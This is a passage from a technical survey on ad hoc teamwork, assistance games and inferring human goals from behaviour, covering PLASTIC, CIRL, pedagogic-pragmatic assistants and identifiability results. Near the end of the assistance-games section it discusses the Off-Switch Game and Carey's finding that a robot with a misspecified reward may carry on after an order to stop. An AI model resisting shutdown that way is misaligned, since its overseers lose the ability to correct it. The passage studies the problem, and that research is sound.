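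Albrecht and Ramamoorthy partly address such cases. Their method lets the designer specify which features of the situation a teammate responds to, and the agent learns the responses from what it observes.

### Catching prey with other people's players

A wrong model does more harm in some tasks than in others. Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC in the pursuit problem, in which four predators on a grid try to surround a randomly moving prey by occupying the four squares next to it. The edges of the grid wrap around, so the prey cannot be cornered. The agent took the place of one predator. Its score was the number of captures in 500 steps, averaged over 1,000 trials.

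PLASTIC plans by simulating many possible futures. For each one, it draws a teammate type at random according to its belief and keeps that type throughout, because switching midway could lead to situations that no single type would produce. It then favors the moves that led to the quickest captures. On a 5-by-5 grid with known teammates, this approximate planner made 91.68 captures, compared with 92.82 for an exact planner. It needed less than ten seconds per trial, while the exact planner needed 12 hours of preparation.

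Barrett and colleagues wrote four kinds of teammate themselves. "Greedy" players head for the nearest free square beside the prey. "Teammate-aware" players let the player farthest from the prey take the closest square. The other two kinds behave partly at random. Students in two computer science classes wrote the remaining teammates, as teams of predators for an assignment that did not mention ad hoc teamwork. The researchers used 12 teams from the first class and 29 from the second, and the students' results in the table are for the 29. For comparison, the researchers also had the agent copy its teammates' behaviour, which amounts to leaving the original player in place.

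| Teammates | Models the agent had | Grid | Captures when copying | Captures with PLASTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The correct one | 5 × 5 | 67.77 | 91.68 |
| Teammate-aware | The correct one | 5 × 5 | 63.88 | 80.45 |
| Greedy, with random detours | The correct one | 20 × 20 | 6.12 | 15.07 |
| Random destinations near the prey | The correct one | 20 × 20 | 2.60 | 14.47 |
| Students' teams | Four, none correct | 20 × 20 | 9.97 | 13.36 |

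When the agent had all four hand-written models and had to work out which one applied, it did only slightly worse than when it was told in advance. More surprisingly, with four wrong models (last row), the agent caught the prey about a third more often than the students' own players did in the same position.

The hand-written models predicted the students' teams poorly. They scored 0.098 on Barrett and colleagues' accuracy scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than treating every move as equally likely. These predictions may still have been useful because any competent predator eventually ends up beside the prey, so the agent can plan around where a teammate is going even if it is wrong about the next step. In the two-item kitchen, by contrast, a single wrong guess loses the point.

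Better models still helped. The agent watched each of the 29 teams for 50,000 steps and learned to predict that team's moves from the players' positions and last two actions. When the researchers left one team out and tested the agent with it, the accuracy score was 0.280, and the agent again beat copying. It did somewhat better when its library included the team it was playing with. Its results also improved when it watched the new team for 100 steps and combined what it saw with its older observations. Watching for only 10 steps helped about as much. The agent had never watched the 12 teams from the first class, but it beat copying by a wide margin with them, using what it had learned from the 29.

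### Seven soccer teams

Soccer has too many possible positions and moves for this kind of planning. Barrett and Stone therefore had the agent learn a complete policy for each team it might join. They used half-field offence, a simulated drill in which the attackers must score within 50 seconds and before the defence takes the ball. The teammates came from seven existing programs, six of which were among the top eight entries in RoboCup's 2013 simulation league.

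The agent played 100,000 episodes with each team and learned which moves led to goals with that team. It also recorded how the game changed from one moment to the next. When it joined an unidentified team, it found the most similar moment in its record for each of the seven teams and compared what happened next in the record with what happened next in the current game. It raised the probability of teams whose records matched, using the milder rule with η = 0.1, and then followed the policy for the most likely team. HBA would instead weigh all the candidates, which should matter most early on, when several teams are still plausible.

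With two attackers against two defenders, the agent soon scored as often as one that knew which team it had joined. An alternative agent chose among the seven policies by trying them and counting goals, and after 100 episodes it was still scoring only 37.7 per cent of the time. A goal or a miss is weak evidence of whether the policy was right and comes only once per episode, whereas the players' movements provide evidence throughout. Without a newcomer, the lone attacker scored 19 per cent of the time.

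The results were similar with four attackers against five defenders. There the agent also overtook a single policy trained on data from all seven teams, but only after the third episode.

The test showed whether the agent could recognise a familiar team, because it joined only the seven teams it had already practised with. Neither version of PLASTIC allows for teammates who learn from the newcomer while they play together.

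### Changing line-ups and unknown tasks

PLASTIC's soccer agent also has trouble with substitutions, because it learns one policy for each whole team. The pursuit version models players individually and can combine those models for a new line-up. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2021), by Arrasy Rahman and colleagues, deals with teams whose members come and go during the task. Their method, GPL, uses a neural network that treats the players as points in a graph, so it can accept any number of them. The network infers something like a type for each player, predicts the player's next action, and estimates the value of the agent's own actions given those predictions. GPL follows the same steps as HBA but uses learned descriptions instead of a list of types.

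*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) extends the problem to several newcomers controlled by one designer. For example, one firm's self-driving cars may have trained together but must share the road with other firms' cars. The newcomers can rely on each other's habits while they adapt to the other agents, but they do not know in advance how many of each group will be present.

In work by Ribeiro and colleagues, the agent does not know the task either. It cannot see its teammates' actions and has only a limited view of its surroundings. For each possible task on its list, it keeps a running estimate of the hidden part of the world, assuming the teammates are carrying out that task optimally, and predicts what it should see next. It raises the probability of tasks whose predictions match what it then sees. It samples its own action from the tasks' solutions, weighting each by the task's probability.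 Computation grows only linearly with the number of tasks, so the list can be long.

Teammates may also have private aims, which Mirsky and colleagues' definition of ad hoc teamwork allows as long as they do not conflict with the common one. For example, a forward who gets a bonus for scoring may dribble where the newcomer expects a pass. If the newcomer assumes every move is meant to help the team, it could mistake the effect of the bonus for a lack of skill.

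One recent method makes use of the whole library without first deciding which entry is right. *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement and Difference Rewards* (2025) starts from policies learned with different teams, each with its own estimate Q_i of how good every action is. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate from any of them:

choose the a that maximises max_i Q_i(s, a)

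If all the estimates were accurate for the current team, the resulting policy would be at least as good as the best single policy in the library. The estimates are only approximate for a new team, and taking the maximum favours the most optimistic one. The method also trains on difference rewards, which credit the agent only with what it adds to the team's result. This should make the estimates depend less on how good the old teammates were. The method worked with new teams in foraging, pursuit and Overcooked, and on real robots.

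Other agents have no library of types. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) trained simple neural networks with memory to play Overcooked with a varied population of partners. The networks had no built-in types or belief update, but the researchers could still read a partner's abilities from a network's internal state, and the networks adapted quickly to partners they had not trained with. This structured representation of the partner developed when the agent could influence who did which job.

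## Assistance games, 2014 to 2020

The newcomers to the soccer and pursuit teams knew the goal and had to learn how their teammates played. An assistant may instead know roughly how people act but not the goal of the person it is helping. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes this situation as a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The person first chooses a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on a computer. The assistant sees the state and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may pass.

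### The person as part of the environment

In this model, the person follows a fixed policy π_H(a | s, θ), which need not be good. The person's actions are then part of the environment, and the assistant faces a POMDP in which only the goal θ is hidden and does not change during the task.

Fern and colleagues proved that in the worst case this problem is as hard as a general POMDP, even when every action of the assistant has a predictable result. Their proof relies on unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. So they looked for a more realistic class of problems with a simple solution.

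In that class, the assistant offers help with one action per turn, such as opening a particular door. The person always accepts if the action suits their goal, and otherwise ignores the offer at no cost. A good rule is to offer whatever suits the largest share of the goals that are still possible, weighted by their starting probabilities. Suppose that Alice may have any of eight equally likely table settings in mind, and Bob offers a wine glass because it would suit five of them. If she refuses, only three settings remain. If the most widely suitable item suits only three settings and she refuses it, then whatever she takes instead also suits at most three. Either way, each refusal removes at least half of the probability, so Bob can be wrong at most three times. In general

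number of refused offers ≤ log₂(1 / starting probability of the true goal)

Fern and colleagues tested assistants of this kind with 12 computer science students. The assistants started with a Boltzmann-rational model of the user and adjusted it to each person's habits where the task was small enough. In one game, the students fetched objects from a grid with doors between its squares, and the assistant opened doors. It saved the students 51 to 55 per cent of the actions that an optimal player would need alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant given the goal would have saved 78 per cent.

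In a cooking game with eight recipes, the saving was 64 per cent for one version of the assistant and 54 per cent for another. The weaker version tended to wait until it was fairly sure of the recipe. Many actions are useful for several goals, so an assistant that waits for certainty misses chances to help when the person has the most work left.

Some of the students took the same route whatever the assistant did, while others changed their plans to use its help. But the person in the model never acts to show the assistant something, because the person's policy does not depend on what the assistant believes.

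### The person as a player

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second decision-maker. They wanted to avoid writing an objective into a machine by hand, because a plausible one can be badly wrong. A vacuum cleaner that earns reward for picking up dirt, for example, does best by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. Their cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, or assistance game, consists of:

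- a set of states S, which both players observe
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible goals, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_A; θ) that both players receive
- the starting probabilities of each state and goal, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

Each game begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal θ, and only the person learns the goal. At each step both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies with the highest expected return. The person's policy can depend on θ and the history so far, while the assistant's can depend only on the history.

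The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, although the game has no explicit rules for either. If Alice uses one move to show Bob which glasses she wants, and they need five fewer moves later as a result, both get a higher return.

Finding the best pair of policies for two players with different information is usually extremely hard, because each has to reason about what the other has privately seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the person a rule, such as "open the left cupboard if you want wine glasses and the right one if you want water glasses". The person takes the action that the rule assigns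 to their goal, and the coordinator sees that action and updates its belief about θ.

The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, so a kitchen with 1,000 states and 20 possible goals gives 20,000 hidden states. The best instruction at any moment depends only on the current state and the belief, because two histories that lead to the same state and belief have the same possible futures with the same probabilities. Alice can also work out Bob's belief, since she has seen every action that went into it.

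She can do this only if they both know which rule she is following. Suppose Bob thinks the left cupboard means wine glasses, but Alice opens it because it is nearer. Bob will form a wrong belief even though his arithmetic is correct. The coordinator does not have this problem, because it chose the rule. The solution therefore depends on an agreement made in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible" to programme a real person and a robot with such an agreement.

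### Paperclips and staples

A small example shows why a person might choose to act less than optimally. A person and an assistant make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, which is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items: two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The assistant sees what the person made, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

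Suppose first that the person takes the most valuable action available, as in standard inverse reinforcement learning. They make two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. An assistant that sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It should now act as though θ were 0.25, according to Ramachandran and Amir's result about averaging rewards, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extend to this game. The assistant therefore makes 90 staples, which are worth 67.5 at that value, rather than 50 of each, which are worth 50.

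If θ is really 0.49, the person's three options lead to these results:

| Person makes | Worth | Assistant then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

A person who knows how the assistant will respond should make one of each, because the greedy choice gains 0.02 on the first move but loses 4.1 on the second.

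For any θ, two staples lead to a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), two paperclips lead to 92θ, and one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51. One of each is the best choice when

51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), so θ ≥ 41/92 ≈ 0.446

51 ≥ 92θ, so θ ≤ 51/92 ≈ 0.554

The person therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, inclusive. The assistant has no reason to change its responses when it learns this. After one of each, its expected value of θ is still 0.5, and after two staples it falls to about 0.22, which favours staples even more. Each policy is now a best response to the other.

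Teaching raises the average total over all values of θ only from 69 to about 69.3, because it changes the outcome only when θ is near the middle. The example proves that acting as an expert would act alone is not always the best way to teach, but it doesn't show that the loss from acting that way is usually large.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulation. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time, and the robot then started from a random square and acted alone. Some places on the grid were worth more than others, and the robot used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer their values from the path. The expert demonstrator collected as much reward as possible. The instructive demonstrator chose the path with the highest value of

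reward along the path − η × (distance from the target feature totals)²

The target is the feature totals that the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true θ, and η sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. In one case with two valuable areas, the instructive demonstrator visited both, while the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little from the expert about the other.

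The researchers drew 500 sets of reward parameters and tested both demonstrators on each, with rewards built from either 3 or 10 features. After instructive demonstrations, the robot lost less reward and estimated the reward parameters more accurately. The robot learned best when it expected the demonstrator to be moderately reliable, because a perfect demonstrator would take the same path under many different rewards. The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path, which most people would not know.

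### Planning without listing every rule

The coordinator's POMDP has few states but a great many actions, since each action includes a complete rule for the person. With |A_H| actions for the person and |A_A| for the assistant, the coordinator has

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_A|

choices at every step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Dhruv Malik and colleagues removed the rules from this count. Their method plans backwards from the end of the task, so when it reaches a given step it already has the assistant's planned response to each thing the person might do. It can therefore calculate how much each action is worth to a person with each possible goal, and work out which one that person would take. The coordinator has only the assistant's |A_A| actions left to choose from, and the resulting policy is still optimal.

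The researchers tried the method on a cooking game. At each step the person and the assistant each prepare one ingredient or nothing, and they earn a reward only if they finish the dish that the person has in mind. With two ingredients, each player has three options. The times are for finding the assistant's optimal policy:

| Possible recipes | Choices per step, old method | Time, old method | Time, new method |
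|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, while the old one had not finished after two hours. Combined with an approximate planner that samples possible futures, the new method also handled games with six and seven ingredients, where two other planners failed. But these games had only a handful of goals, and it was not until 2025 that Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants for a very large set of goals.

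The change also removes the need to assume that the person is perfectly rational. The method can use any model in which the probability of an action depends on its value, including the Boltzmann formula. The values now account for how the assistant will respond, so the modeled person can make mistakes and still try to teach.

### Reading an action as a message

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had already combined teaching with human error, using ideas from research on how people teach each other. A pedagogic person chooses actions partly for what they will reveal. A pragmatic assistant expects this, much as a listener assumes that a speaker chose their words for a reason. In their model, the person chooses an action with probability

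π_H(a | s, b, a_A; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a, a_A; θ))

where b is the assistant's belief and a_A is the assistant's current action, which the person sees before choosing. The older Boltzmann formula has no b in it. The value Q depends on what the assistant will do next, which depends on how it interprets the action, which in turn depends on π_H. Fisac and colleagues handle this circle by working backwards through the task. At each step they look for a way of acting and a way of interpreting that fit each other.

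In one example, the person wants soup, but the assistant believes they want salad. The person does nothing for one turn. A literal assistant assumes the person is acting as though the assistant already knew the goal, so it learns too little from this to change its belief. A pragmatic assistant reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

Fisac and colleagues then compared a pedagogic person and pragmatic assistant with a literal pair in games with four recipes:

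| Reliability of the simulated person | Correct recipe, literal pair | Correct recipe, pragmatic-pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The comparison changes both players at once, so it doesn't show what happens when a pragmatic assistant meets a person who isn't teaching. Malik and colleagues tested that in their own cooking game. When the simulated person taught, the pair made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time, even if the person made Boltzmann errors. When the person acted as though alone, success fell to about 70 per cent for a rational person and about 40 per cent for an error-prone one. In a small pilot study, which they describe as very preliminary, they found signs that real people do teach.

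Even two players who both expect teaching can misunderstand each other. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a blue or red button to request a blue or red object. Pressing blue for blue is the obvious code, but pressing blue for red works equally well if both players use it. The paperclip game also has a reverse code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples". With that code, a person who wants only staples gets a total of 90 instead of 92, and neither player could do better by changing alone. Fisac and colleagues suggest that assistants should consider which code people find most natural.

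Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, build a natural starting point into the reasoning itself. Their assistant works through four imagined players:

1. A person who ignores the assistant and chooses equally among the actions that would be best if they worked alone.
2. A literal assistant that interprets actions on that assumption and usually, but not always, makes the best response.
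3. A teaching person who chooses the action to which this literal assistant will respond best.
4. A pragmatic assistant that interprets actions as coming from the teaching person.

They apply this to a building task. Two blocks are already in place, and the person and the assistant will each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A correct block earns a point and a wrong one loses a point.

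Someone who wants A and ignores the assistant will certainly start at the side, and someone who wants B will do so half the time. If the literal assistant's belief in A was b, a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.2, the new belief in A is only a third, so the assistant puts its block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top instead, the assistant becomes certain of B and completes it with a block at the side. Whenever b starts below one third, a person who wants A can't get it by any move, however rational the assistant takes them to be.

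The pragmatic assistant takes into account that a person who wants B is safer starting with a block on top. That block makes the literal assistant certain that the goal is B, whereas a block at the side leaves some chance that it will act as though the goal were A. A teaching person who wants B therefore starts on top, so the pragmatic assistant can infer from a block at the side that the goal is A. It then completes the right shape whatever it believed at first, and the person loses nothing by signalling the goal this way.

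Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game if each goal has its own signalling actions and using them does not reduce the person's reward. The paperclip game fails both conditions, because the person has only three actions for infinitely many values of θ and sometimes must give up a little reward to send the right signal. The proof also applies only in the limit where people are perfectly rational. If b is 0.2 and the imagined literal assistant chooses its response with β = 5, the person's two possible first moves differ in value by about 0.07 points out of a possible 2, which many people would not notice.

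Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts about whether pragmatic assistants are worth the risk when a person may not be teaching. They reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control over it. This helps if the person can see what went wrong and try another signal, but it could be a disadvantage if the person never meant to send one.

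### Learning a code through repeated play

All these methods work out a solution before the players meet. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the two players instead learn over many short rounds. In each round, the person sees a preference, which may differ from the previous round's, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and then both see the reward.

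With 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching through them by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. The menu lists one response for each action the person might take, and the person picks the entry that best suits their current preference. Adding an entry helps less when the menu already has good ones, and problems with such diminishing returns can be solved approximately and efficiently.

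The person's algorithm keeps track of a good pair of policies and rarely changes it. The assistant's algorithm learns a separate response to each of the person's actions and can follow the occasional change. Over T rounds they earn at least

(1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − a term that grows roughly as T^(3/4)

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher one unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The second term grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but halving the loss it adds per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing policy changes, the term grows only as √T, and halving that loss takes four times as many rounds.

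This is the first guarantee that two separate learners can find a good code efficiently, but it requires strong assumptions. The person must also run the algorithm, and the assistant, unlike Bob, sees the reward after every round. The preferences must be fixed in advance, so they cannot depend on what the assistant does. Each round has only one action and one response, which rules out most household tasks.

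### Helping before the goal is clear

If we replace the person in an assistance game with a fixed model of how people act, the assistant again faces a POMDP of the kind Fern and colleagues studied. Researchers call this an assistance POMDP. Rohin Shah and colleagues used it in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) to argue against a common alternative, first learning a reward function from human feedback and then acting to maximise it.

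Suppose an assistant has to bake a pie, and the person who knows which filling they want is out of the room. A system that learns first and acts later has to guess or wait for an answer. An assistant that treats the goal as a hidden part of the state can make the pastry now, since every pie needs it, and ask about the filling when the person comes back. It does not need to ask about cherries if the kitchen has none. It can also learn from what the person does, so if they start peeling apples, it may not need to ask.

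A system with separate phases could imitate some of this if its designers anticipated each case. The assistant instead chooses all its actions through a single calculation, weighing the benefits and drawbacks of asking a question as it would for any other action. This is much harder to compute, because the assistant has to plan for everything it might later learn. Shah and colleagues demonstrated the advantages in very small environments, where exact planning is possible.

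Their argument, like the original game, assumes that the person knows the goal. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a person who is still learning what they like. The person chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts and sees what each pull earns, while the assistant sees only which arm the person chose. Chan and colleagues found that playing better alone does not always lead to better results with the assistant's help. Someone who repeats an arm after every win and switches after every loss may play crudely, but the assistant can infer from each choice whether the previous pull won.

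*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) deals with helping people who have systematic biases. Earlier models assumed these biases were known, but this paper treats both the biases and the reward as hidden from the assistant. The assistant can only give advice, and it uses a model of the person to predict how they will act on it.

Uncertainty about the goal can also give an assistant a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. Suppose the robot gives the plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case applies and will stop the robot only when the plan is bad, letting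 them decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The advantage disappears if the robot is already certain, and it shrinks if the person often makes the wrong choice. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that a programming error can also remove the advantage. If the designers leave the person's real concern out of every reward function the robot considers, the plan may look good under all of them. An order to stop then gives the robot no evidence that the plan is bad, and it may carry on even though it is still uncertain which of those reward functions is right.

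## What behaviour cannot reveal about goals, 2018 onward

Every assistant described so far relies on an assumption about how a person with a given goal will act, and that assumption may be wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an assistant cannot do without such an assumption, because watching a person is not enough to learn both their goal and how they pursue it.

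Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The assistant observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R). To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the assistant is given the full policy, which specifies what the person would do in every state.

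### Three explanations for one wine glass

Suppose Alice always takes a wine glass when she could have taken a water glass. At least three explanations fit:

| How Alice plans | Her reward for a wine glass | What is going on |
|---|---|---|
| Rationally: she takes the action with the highest reward | +1 | She wants a wine glass and gets one |
| Anti-rationally: she takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | She wants to avoid wine glasses and always fails |
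| Indifferently: she takes a wine glass whatever the rewards are | 0 | She wants nothing and acts from habit |

All three explanations predict the same action every time, so watching another thousand dinners would not help Bob choose between them. New kitchens would not help either, because the explanations can cover every kitchen. Any reward fits Alice's behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards.

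Bob can't play safe either, because R and −R both fit what he has seen. Any policy's losses under the two rewards add up to the gap between the best and the worst policy, so one of the losses must be at least half of that gap.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A program containing a planner and a reward can always compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The explanations in the table come close to this limit because each can consist of the policy plus a line or two, such as "the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does". Changing two signs also turns any sensible explanation into its opposite while adding almost nothing to its length.

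A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must also specify which of Alice's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A policy describes only what they paid, while a full explanation must also specify how much of the price was bias and why the bias was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but do not prove it. Their argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character.

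They conclude that an assistant needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot come from observation. People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Boltzmann rationality is one example, and even assuming that "Alice is not trying to fail" rules out the anti-rational planner.

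Cases are harder when both explanations are sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who stays in rather than folding. She may want the money and have worked out that her opponent's hand is probably worse. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites. Watching her play when she knows his cards would show which one she has, but only if we assume that she wants the same thing in both games.

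Manipulation raises the same problem. When someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, either they now want it or the advertisement has overridden what they want. The purchase looks the same in both cases, so an assistant that assumes people are rational will count either one as a success.

### Ambiguity that does no harm

Even if Bob knows how Alice plans, several rewards can fit her behaviour, as Ng and Russell found. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which rewards an observer cannot tell apart, even with unlimited data. For a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β, there are two ways to change the reward without changing the behaviour.

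One is potential shaping, which adds a term built from any function Φ of the state:

R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose that R₁ gives 1 for putting a glass on the table, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 1 while Alice holds a glass and 0 otherwise. R₂ then gives 0.9 for picking the glass up, 0 for putting it on the table, and −1 for putting it back in the cupboard. Under both rewards, picking the glass up and putting it on the table has a discounted return of 0.9, and picking it up and putting it back has a return of 0. Along any path, the terms that R₂ adds to R₁ cancel except one that depends only on the starting state, so Bob would make the same choices with either reward and doesn't need to know which is right.

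The other way is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. If a cupboard door in Alice's kitchen sticks half the time, a reward of 1 when it opens and 0 when it sticks has the same average as a reward of 3 when it opens and −2 when it sticks, so the change makes no difference there. But if the door in the second apartment opens nine times out of ten, pulling it is worth 0.9 under the first reward and 2.5 under the second, and Bob may choose wrongly. Skalse and colleagues prove that if enough of the environment changes, the old behaviour puts essentially no limit on what the learned reward might be in the new one. This depends on rewards that vary with the outcome of an action. If Bob can assume that the reward depends only on the current state, such as what is on the table, this particular ambiguity disappears.

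The goals of a perfectly rational person are harder to infer than those of someone who makes Boltzmann errors. These errors become rarer as the stakes rise, so their frequency shows how much the person cares about the choice. Without errors, an observer learns only which option the person considers best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this analysis and describes exactly what ambiguity about a person's goals remains under the three most common models of human behaviour. Cao and colleagues had already found that observing the same person in several environments reduces this ambiguity.

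### When the human model is slightly wrong

Real people are neither perfectly rational nor perfectly Boltzmann-rational, so it matters how much harm a small error in the model does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a wrong β does no harm given unlimited data, because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. But a helper often has to act after a step or two, when the wrong β can still mislead it, as in the tea example.

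Other errors can be much worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions affect the world, no method of the usual kind can guarantee an error below 0.5.

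Potential shaping makes this possible. Suppose the observer assumes that γ is 0.90, and let Φ be 1,000 whenever a glass is on the table. At 0.90 the added terms cancel, so the reward with those terms explains the behaviour as well as the sensible one does. If Alice plans with 0.91, the terms leave (0.90 − 0.91) × 1,000 = −10 for every step that a glass spends on the table, which far outweighs the 1 point for putting it there.

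A method that favoured small rewards would never select such a strange reward. Skalse and Abate agree that the inference may work if some rewards are ruled out in advance, as long as the true reward is not among them. They also prove that no continuous model of behaviour can guarantee a good result if the observed policy is even slightly off. One reason is that people with very weak preferences act almost alike, even when those preferences are opposite. Their rewards are opposites on the scale, although mistaking one of these people for another would do them very little harm.

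Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They, too, begin with a worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can invent a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. To do this, they alter the person's behaviour only at the precise actions in the demonstrations, which a real bias would hardly ever do. They then assume that behaviour changes smoothly with the goal, in a sense called strong log-concavity, and prove that

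average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

where c measures how sharply behaviour depends on the goal. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the bound. The bound can be very loose, though. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their formula limits the divergence only to about 11, which would allow almost any behaviour.

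In their experiments, which are more informative, they simulated people who underestimated the role of chance, were short-sighted, or were still learning the task. In each case the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the bias. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players handled gravity badly and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers' estimate of the pad's location improved steadily as they shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play towards a policy cloned from these players.

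In all these tests, the observer had to infer a single number, such as the position of the pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best, and Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true. The two sets of results are compatible, because small errors in the model seem to do little damage when the observer has a short and sensible list of possible goals, but this is not assured when almost any reward is possible.

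*Human irrationality* (2021) compared observers who knew a simulated person's bias with observers who always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality made inferences about the person's goals less accurate, and this effect was far larger than the differences between biases. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead may settle for a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the larger reward isn't worth much more to them.

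The goal an observer infers also depends on which options they think the person had. If Alice takes a water glass because she can't see the wine glasses, but Bob thinks she can, he will conclude that she prefers water glasses. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the worst case such a mistake pushes the observer strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

### Mistaking an ordinary action for a lesson

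A pragmatic assistant assumes that people act partly to teach it, and a literal one assumes that they don't. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer when the assistant doesn't know what kind of person it has met. They proved that in any game with a shared reward, the pairs rank as follows:

1. A teaching person with a pragmatic assistant
2. A teaching person with a literal assistant
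3. An ordinary person with a literal assistant
4. An ordinary person with a pragmatic assistant

The proof has three steps. When the person is teaching, the pragmatic assistant does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to teaching. When the person is acting ordinarily, the literal assistant does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best response to ordinary behaviour. A teaching person does at least as well with the literal assistant as an ordinary person does, because Milli and Dragan define teaching that way. Mistaking an ordinary action for a lesson is therefore never better than missing a lesson, and is usually worse.

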